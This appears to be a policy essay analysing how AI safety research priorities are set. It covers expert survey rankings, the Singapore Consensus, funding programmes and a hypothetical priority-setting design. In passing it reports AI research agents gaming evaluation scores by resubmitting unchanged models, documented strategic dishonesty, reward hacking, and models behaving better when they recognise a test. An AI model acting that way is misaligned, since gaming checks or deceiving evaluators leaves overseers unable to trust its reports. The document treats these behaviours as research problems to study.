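O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) describe their *Expert Survey* as the first to rank a comprehensive set of technical areas. They observe that neither Anwar and colleagues nor the first Singapore Consensus tried to rank research directions.

In one survey of AI safety researchers, the organizers took most of their initial list of research areas from recent literature, particularly Anwar and colleagues, and revised it after consulting about 15 experts. The final list had 105 areas in 20 categories. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written papers on these areas, and 53 took part. Respondents chose the categories they knew about and rated the areas within them, making 546 assessments in total, or about five per area.

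Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area:

- **Importance:** solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of additional funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. These areas came first:

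| Rank and area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2. Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3. Testing whether models deceive, scheme, manipulate people or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
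| 4. Monitoring and supervising LLM agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5. Testing for cyber-attack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6. Finding hidden or previously unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

By their count, nine of the top 15 areas concern evaluation, detection or monitoring. Every area in the category on interactions between AI systems ranked in the top 30. Theoretical work ranked low, and the bottom three areas all concern the mathematics of how neural networks learn.

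The ranking depends heavily on the budget in the second statement. Access control, which means preventing unauthorised people from reaching a model, tied for third in importance with a score of 4.75, but its tractability score of only 2.75 put it 44th overall. A government with $200 million to spend over ten years should not treat it as the 44th priority. O'Brien and colleagues recognise this and separately list nine areas, most of them in computer security, as important but hard to advance on a small budget.

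Spending the assumed $10 million on each of the top 15 areas would cost $150 million. A funder with $30 million could afford only three, and would need to know whether the order at the top of the list is reliable.

### How easily the order changes

The first place rests on three importance ratings, all of them 5. If one of those people had answered 3 instead, the average would have been 4.33 and the promise score would have been

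4.33 × 4.25 = 18.42

This would move the area from first to sixth. The second-placed area is almost as vulnerable, because taking one point off a single importance rating would move it to fifth. The sixth-placed area has 16 ratings for each statement, so taking two points off one importance rating would lower its score by only 0.53.

Averages of sixteen ratings are still quite uncertain. For that area, O'Brien and colleagues reported a variance of 0.38 in the importance ratings and 0.20 in the tractability ratings. If the errors in the two averages are independent, a rough 95% interval for its promise score is 17.0 to 20.2. Most of the other areas in the top 15 have scores within this range, even though the experts agreed more closely about this area than about almost any other.

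The published top 15 also departs from the survey's own rule. O'Brien and colleagues write that an area needed an average of at least 4 for both importance and tractability, but two areas on the list average below 4 for tractability: safety in interactions between AI agents (3.86) and understanding how LLMs reason (3.50). The second also appears on the list of areas that are hard to advance on a small budget. Applying the rule to the full results still gives 15 areas, but replaces the two low-scoring areas with communication and transparency between AI systems, and with aligning AI with several sets of values at once.

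This looks like a mistake in preparing the table. O'Brien and colleagues rank evaluation methodology 12th in their discussion, but the table lists it 14th. It would be 12th without the two areas that break the rule. The mistake matters little for an area near the bottom of the list, though it may matter to a researcher applying for funding to study that area.

A larger problem is that different people rated different areas. Each area on interactions between AI systems had about seven raters, probably mostly the same people. If those people tend to give high marks, the whole category will score higher. The childhood diarrhoea exercise had the same problem, because separate teams scored separate subjects. A future survey could ask everyone to rate the same five areas as well as their own, so that the organisers could see who marks generously and adjust for it.

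People may also favour the field they have chosen to work in. O'Brien and colleagues invited researchers partly because of their papers on these areas, and because the survey was anonymous, they couldn't check whether people had rated their own work more highly. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable, which O'Brien and colleagues treat as a strong signal. But this result is unsurprising if the experts were rating their own fields.

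The ranking's broad patterns are more reliable than the position of any single area. Theory ranked low even where more people rated it. The bottom three areas, all theoretical, had only three raters each, but six other theoretical areas, on subjects such as decision theory and mathematical proofs of safety, had 10 to 12 each and ranked between 45th and 72nd. The high ranking of evaluation has similar support, since several evaluation areas had 14 to 16 raters.

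One recommendation doesn't follow clearly from the results. O'Brien and colleagues advise funders to support scalable oversight tools within two years because of their high promise and strong expert consensus, but the survey's five scalable oversight areas ranked between 32nd and 69th. The advice makes sense if they meant monitoring of LLM agents, which ranked fourth and had one of the lowest levels of disagreement, but a funder who took it literally would support areas that ranked much lower.

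O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge most of the survey's weaknesses. They describe the results as directional and ask readers to treat them as one piece of evidence among many. They warn that the number of machine-learning academics may have skewed the results towards topics popular in that field, and that the $10 million budget puts long-term work at a disadvantage. Respondents suggested 16 research directions that the list had missed. Of the 43 people who answered questions about themselves, roughly half were academics and only one worked mainly for a government. The published results don't separate academics from company researchers, so readers can't tell whether the two groups disagree.

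### The 29 areas without a rank

O'Brien and colleagues ranked only 76 of the 105 areas. They dropped the other 29 because two or fewer people had rated their importance or their tractability. Most of the missing areas belonged to five categories that disappeared entirely:

| Category | Areas dropped |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 6 of 6 |
| Ethics | 5 of 5 |
| Privacy | 5 of 5 |
| Accountability | 4 of 4 |
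| Safety of systems other than LLMs | 4 of 4 |
| How LLMs learn, reason and improve with scale | 4 of 7 |
| Testing for specific dangers | 1 of 4 |

Dropping them was sensible, since an average of two ratings means very little. But hardly anyone had rated privacy, and a reader who sees only the ranking could easily assume that experts had considered it and judged it unimportant. The organisers noticed the gaps while the survey was running and wrote to 45 more experts in neglected categories, but this evidently wasn't enough.

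The one area missing from the table's last row is testing how far AI can automate AI research. The 2026 Singapore Consensus makes measuring this automation a priority because developers now widely use AI to build new models and supervise their safety. It also recommends research on ways to identify AI-generated text, which were part of the accountability category. An area can therefore drop out of a survey because too few people rated it and still matter to a larger group a year later.

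The ranks that areas did receive can also become outdated. Filtering dangerous material out of training data fell under two of the survey's areas, ranked 38th and 62nd. Later in 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (a different O'Brien) found that filtering out text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning that knowledge than methods applied after training did. Casper and Mindermann cite this result and recommend data filtering for three of their seven policy areas. The survey's respondents weren't necessarily wrong to doubt filtering in early 2025, before this evidence existed.

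The survey and the Singapore Consensus agree on much else, including the need for better tests of dangerous abilities and closer monitoring of agents. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent sources would give, because both started partly from the work of Anwar and colleagues, and at least two researchers who gave feedback on the survey also contributed to the first Singapore edition. The survey can't confirm the case for societal resilience, since it covered only technical work on models and their immediate surroundings.

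### What became of the earlier priorities

The second Singapore edition comes close to a follow-up of the first. Casper and Mindermann begin most topics with a short note on recent developments, and some of these correspond to steps of completion:

| Topic | Recent developments | Nearest step |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous knowledge so that it can't be retrained | Current methods resist only several hundred steps of hostile retraining | Under way |
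| Truthfulness | Leading models make fewer false statements, but researchers have documented strategic dishonesty | Partly answered |
| Secure access for outside auditors | Researchers know that it is possible, but developers have not put much of it into practice | Partly answered, little used |

These notes are useful to anyone choosing a project, but they don't record which studies began because of the 2025 edition, how much funding followed it or how many of its questions researchers have answered. Fifteen months passed between the first meeting and the second report, so few new studies could have finished by then. A proper follow-up would also need narrower questions, because nobody could tell when research on a topic as broad as "system evaluations" was complete.

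Researchers have had longer to work on the five problems from 2016. Two of them, reward hacking and the supervision of systems that people can't easily check, still appear by name in the 2026 edition, which also discusses unwanted side effects and behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The fifth, safe exploration, has no heading there, and in the survey it belonged to an area that too few people rated. Ten years of research has not solved all five problems, but this is a poor measure of progress, because researchers can learn a great deal about reward hacking without eliminating it.

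Some problems remain even though researchers have found methods that work. Casper and Mindermann write that researchers had predicted certain prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to reduce them, but market incentives had not been enough to prevent them. They describe the science of keeping abuse images out of AI systems as comparatively mature and say the main obstacle is adoption. Further studies would do little for priorities like these unless companies also had a reason to use the results.

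## Running an exercise among AI companies, academics and governments

A researcher who wants to study a priority from a health exercise usually needs money and patients. An AI safety researcher may need a company's permission as well as money, because companies own the leading models, much of the computing power for experiments on them, and the records of what has gone wrong in use. Governments fund some of the research and regulate the companies. Each group therefore has its own interest in which questions are listed, and companies can block work on a priority even after everyone has agreed to it.

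### What each group stands to gain

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes three commercial reasons for a company to do safety research: it can protect the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. A company might push for research that serves these interests and resist a question whose answer could justify stricter rules. Among the participants, only the company knows which questions its staff have already answered without publishing.

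Academics often can't study the leading models closely, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend that governments subsidise access for them. Delaney and colleagues suggest that research on how models work internally suits universities because it doesn't need the largest models and leads to publishable papers. Academics could rank that work highly for the same reasons, even if a less convenient topic mattered more. Many would also be applying for funding allocated according to the list of priorities.

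Government safety institutes tend to want results that somebody can use soon. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes their research as mainly empirical and intended for governments and companies to act on. Officials might therefore prefer a test that could inform next year's rules over theoretical work that could take ten years. Company staff may also not want to describe weaknesses in their models in front of a regulator.

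These groups also fund and advise one another. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI provided £5.6 million (about 21%) of the £27 million in a British fund for research on AI alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. The fund's seven listed advisers include a Google DeepMind researcher and Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. Expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the proposals, so these ties aren't evidence of favouritism. But such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, so organisers need a rule that people declare their interests and don't score their own organisation's proposals.

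### Which topics rivals can share

Some participants won't want to work together on everything, because companies compete with each other and governments do too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks for a country that cooperates with a rival. The research could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a way to break into a shared system.

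They then consider four areas of research:

| Area | What rivals might share | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm a claim about a model or a data centre, such as how much computing power a company used | Inspectors may learn about a site's security, or one side may build in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident, or standards for protecting model files | A country may push for standards that favour its own companies |
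| Infrastructure | Software for running safety tests, or a shared computing centre | A partner could use shared computers to build harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers | Methods that draw out a model's dangerous abilities could help a rival develop them |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against cooperation on the last two. They based the comparison on their own reasoning and historical examples. They didn't consider the benefits of each area, so organisers can use their assessment to judge what is easiest to share, but not what is most worth studying.

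Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers already write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Since 2017, American researchers' most common foreign co-authors on AI safety papers have been Chinese, although most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author.

Casper and Mindermann take a similar approach in the 2026 Singapore Consensus. They define "areas of mutual interest" as research and information that developers can share with minimal downside, and compare them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. Their examples include certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, as well as agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk. The Consensus isn't independent support for Bucknall and colleagues, because it cites their paper, whose co-authors include Mindermann and Bengio, a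 member of the Singapore steering committee.

### Whether agreement favours uncontroversial topics

Companies and governments may settle on priorities that threaten none of them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals can avoid revealing secrets by testing models for false or biased content instead of the ability to carry out cyber attacks. Yet tests for cyber-attack abilities and for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers were both in the top five of O'Brien and colleagues' survey. A list limited to topics that rivals could comfortably study together would probably leave out both.

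However, people can agree that a question is important without working on it together. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which the parties work jointly, from coordination, in which they accept a common goal and pursue it separately. For example, American and Chinese laboratories could each test their own models for biological dangers, keep the test questions secret, and tell each other only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold. The party that is ahead can also share a finished technique. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons, because both sides gained from avoiding an accident.

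An uncontroversial topic can also be valuable. American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests, which helped their governments make progress on arms control. Research on how to check a data centre's computing use might similarly help governments progress towards an agreement on AI.

These replies show that a shared list can include sensitive topics, but not that participants will choose them. Organisers can check whether they do by asking two people to mark each candidate question as sensitive or not before scoring. If a third of the candidates are sensitive and none of the retained priorities are, the objection was probably right.

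### From a list to funded work

Companies fund AI safety research, as do governments and charities, so other funders need to know what companies will do anyway. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They assigned each paper to a single approach, then judged whether the companies had much incentive to do more.

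| Approach | Papers | Likely to stay neglected by companies |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 (39%) | |
| How models work internally | 19 (24%) | |
| Reliable behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 (13%) | |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 (11%) | |
| Power-seeking | 3 (4%) | |
| Honesty | 3 (4%) | |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 (3%) | Yes |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 (3%) | |
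| Deliberately flawed models for testing safety methods | 1 (1%) | Yes |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Yes |
| Controlling systems that may be misaligned | 0 | |

Four of the 11 approaches accounted for 69 of the 80 papers. The count doesn't measure how much money or staff time each approach received, and it leaves out unpublished work. Delaney and colleagues considered incentives partly for that reason.

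The figures are now out of date. In 2026, for example, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme published methods for reducing deception and power-seeking. The earlier count included only three papers under the heading nearest to each topic. The gap in research on interactions between AI systems is consistent with that category's high ranking in O'Brien and colleagues' survey.

The British fund, the Alignment Project, is an example of how a government institute can turn broad priorities into projects. The AI Security Institute's call for proposals included two priority questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The first is close to the control research on which the three companies had published nothing by mid-2024.

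These questions are broad, but they let applicants supply narrower ones. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The fund's website, *The Alignment Project* (AI Security Institute), gives the range of grants. The institute also ran a smaller programme on protecting the social systems and critical infrastructure that use AI.

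| | Alignment Project | Systemic safety grants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 800 | More than 300 |
| Shortlisted | 101 | 82 |
| Awards | 60 | 20 |
| Size of each grant | £50,000 to £1 million | Up to £200,000 |
| Total | £27 million | £4 million at most |

Fewer than one in 13 applicants to either programme won a grant. A shortage of proposals was not the main limit, though many may have been weak. The average Alignment Project grant was about £450,000.

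The institute judged Alignment Project proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. None of these criteria directly covers whether a company would do the same work without a grant. The fund still supported at least one of the neglected approaches by backing LawZero, which is trying to build a system that is safe by design.

### How soon the list needs a review

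The two Singapore meetings took place almost 13 months apart, and the second edition came out about two months after its meeting. If the organisers keep to that timetable, an incident that became public just after the May 2026 meeting could not affect the list until about August 2027. The meeting was too early to consider the AI incidents that companies disclosed from July 2026 onwards, so it isn't yet clear how much they will change these shared priorities.

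Earlier incidents added urgency to topics that the first edition already covered in some form. Casper and Mindermann connect suicides and other harm to vulnerable users with a need for faster and broader checks for unknown risks before release. They also call for harder cyber tests after Anthropic reported that somebody had used its model in a largely automated set of attacks. After a serious incident, a steering group could therefore start by reconsidering the order and budgets of existing topics, without collecting new submissions.

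Funders' plans can change just as quickly. In February 2026, the UK government said that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. The AI Security Institute has since said on the fund's website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Organisers who had counted on the second round when deciding how many priorities to keep would now have too many.

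An annual review is therefore too slow for this field. Two reviews a year would be manageable, with an extra one when an incident meets a definition the steering group wrote beforehand. Without such a definition, each member could call for a review whenever the news helped their own topic.

### Whether automated research raises the limit

AI systems that do research could let a steering group retain more questions. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their exciting directions for alignment research far outnumber the people they have to work on them.

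In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the strongest evidence for such a gain. They gave teams of five AI agents one problem at a time, such as deception or flattery of users, and up to 48 hours to find training methods that reduced it. The agents tried methods on small models, saw the scores on three to five public tests, and tried again. For all ten problems, the best methods improved results on a further test the agents had never seen.

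For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method scored higher than theirs on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960. One researcher's eight hours cost $1,200 at the study's pay rate.

This comparison favours the agents. They could improve their methods after seeing the scores, while the people could not, and the winner was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck raised its score. The $4 covers only running the AI model behind the agent, not the experiments or the work of building reliable tests. Chen and colleagues recognise that the contest was unequal and treat it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests and agents search for methods.

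They also found that giving agents a human idea to start from didn't help. Human priorities still shaped the work, because people had already chosen the ten problems and the tests for each, which is the kind of decision a priority-setting exercise makes.

A method that succeeds on a test may not work on the systems that matter. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine AI agents studied how a weak model can train a stronger one. At a cost of about $18,000, they closed 97% of the performance gap between the two models, while two human researchers closed 23%. When Anthropic tried the best method on one of its own production models, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic concludes that checking results, rather than producing ideas, could become the main limit on alignment research.

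Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why checking may be difficult. Many judgements in alignment research have no clear test, and people make systematic mistakes about them. If developers train agents to win human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents built on the same model may also share errors, so ten studies that agree could provide little more evidence than one. The paper offers arguments rather than experiments, but it addresses the questions that the studies of automated researchers avoided.

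A simple calculation shows what this means for the length of a list:

questions finished = T / (r + c)

T is the number of months of skilled human work available, r is the human work needed to research one question, and c is the human work needed to check the answer. Suppose T is 80.

| Situation | Research per question | Checking per question | Questions finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the research | 8 months | 2 months | 8 |
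| Agents do most of it, and a good test exists | 2 months | 2 months | 20 |
| Agents do most of it, but their results are harder to check | 2 months | 8 months | 8 |

In the last row, checking takes up all the time saved on research. Even if research took no human time, a team that needed two months to check each answer could finish only 40 questions.

Checking will take some effort even where good tests exist. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a method they reported, but they can't tell from their monitor how much cheating it missed.

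The evidence so far supports a longer list only for problems with several good tests. For other problems, organisers should assume that capacity hasn't grown until someone shows that people can check the results. Bowkis and colleagues class steering research and allocating resources as hard-to-check tasks, which is a good reason to leave the choice of priorities to people.

### A full design, as an illustration

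The exercise below is invented. It assumes a fund of £27 million over two years, the size of the Alignment Project, and several companies that have agreed to consider requests for access.

The steering group has 12 members: four from companies, four from universities and four from governments. Within each group, one member comes from North America, one from Europe, one from China and one from elsewhere. Judging by listed affiliation, the 2026 Singapore steering committee was less balanced. Ten of its 14 members were at universities or research institutes, one was at a government agency and one was at an industry body. With equal seats, no group can set the rules alone. If a government declines its seat, the seat stays empty so nobody else gains a vote. A chair from outside the field runs the meetings without voting.

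The organisers invite research questions from anyone, including users' organisations and charities, but accept at most five from each organisation. AI can now write a plausible research question in seconds, so without a limit they could receive thousands. For each question, submitters describe what result would count as an answer and which models or data they would need. They must not include instructions for an attack.

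Suppose 400 submissions arrive. Two people merge them independently, to catch any change of meaning, and then agree on 60 candidate questions. The organisers check whether published evidence already answers any of the 60. Each company also tells one independent reviewer, in confidence, whether it has answered any of them, so that the fund doesn't pay to repeat unpublished work.

Sixty people then score the candidates, 20 from each group and 15 from each region. This is slightly more than the 45 to 55 scorers that gave fairly stable results for newborn health. Everyone scores all 60 questions, unlike in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. There are three criteria:

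- how much an answer would reduce serious harm
- how likely researchers are to answer the question with the money and access on offer
- how unlikely the work is to happen without the fund

That makes 180 judgements, which take three hours at one a minute. Paying everyone $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, would cost $27,000, a tiny part of the fund.

The organisers publish average scores for each group and each region. They shortlist the top six questions from each group and the top three from each region, which gives at most 30, the JLA's limit for a workshop. Fifteen people can provide only a rough regional ranking, so the workshop discusses each region's top three questions but doesn't guarantee them a place on the final list.

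Twenty-four people attend the workshop, two for each combination of group and region. They rank the shortlist privately, discuss it in small mixed groups with outside facilitators, and then rank it privately again to decide the result. Because the rankings are private, a company researcher can change their mind without telling an employer or a regulator. Two of the eight places on the final list go to the best questions that need more than two years, because the second criterion would otherwise count against them.

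The budget limits the number of priorities to eight. The organisers hold back 20% of the £27 million for checking results and for studies that overrun. The remaining £21.6 million gives each priority an average of £2.7 million, enough for six grants of £450,000. Some questions would need more and others less, and the organisers would adjust the cut-off to match. They publish the next eight questions as a reserve list.

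Before publication, each priority gets an entry like this one:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Can outside testers detect when a model behaves better because it recognises a test? |
| What counts as an answer | A method that works on models from three companies, confirmed by a team that didn't develop it |
| Owner | A named university researcher, with one paid day a week for the role |
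| Budget | £2.7 million, plus £500,000 for checking |
| Access agreement | Three companies provide named models for 18 months and may delay publication by up to 30 days, for security reasons only |
| How rivals take part | Each country tests its own companies' models, and all of them publish the method |
| First review | Six months after publication |

The access agreement matters as much as the budget. The Alignment Project offers researchers computing power and credits for using models, but researchers studying past incidents may also need a company's private records. The 30-day limit gives a company time to fix a weakness without letting it hide an embarrassing result.

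If a company refuses access, the priority stays on the list with a public note that it is blocked, and its funding can go to a reserve question in the meantime. If blocked priorities were dropped, a company could remove any question it disliked by refusing to cooperate.

The six-month review mainly checks that the work has started. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set a deadline of 10 September 2025 for first applications, and the government announced the awards more than five months later, in February 2026. At that pace, the fund would have new grants but hardly any results after six months. It should therefore open its call on the day the list comes out and decide faster. The AI Security Institute promised decisions within four weeks of a full application to its separate Challenge Fund.

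Reviews needn't create much extra work, because both British programmes pay researchers monthly after they report on agreed milestones, and the owner can reuse those reports. At each review, the steering group also updates its estimate of the money available and checks whether new tests have made any question suitable for automated research.

### Signs that the exercise is failing

Organisers should write down the warning signs before they start, when nobody yet has a favourite priority to defend. These would suit the design above:

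- Fewer than 15 people from any group complete the scoring, or a group leaves two or more of its four seats empty.
- Seven or eight of the final priorities were in one group's top eight after scoring, and no more than three were in either of the other groups' top eight.
- Sensitive questions made up a large share of the candidates but are missing from the final list.
- Companies were already doing most of the work on the list, according to the independent reviewer.
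- The workshop has reworded a question so broadly that its owner can't say what would count as an answer.
- Three or more priorities have no signed access agreement after six months.
- Results are arriving faster than anyone can check them for two reviews in a row.
- Owners report grants and meetings after 18 months but can't name a result that a company or government has used.

One of these signs may have an innocent explanation, such as two groups agreeing with the third once they have heard its reasons. The steering group can check this by comparing the private rankings from before and after the discussion. A backlog of unchecked results is more urgent. The steering group should stop funding new projects and spend the money on checking, because a wrong answer that developers trust could do more harm than an unanswered question.
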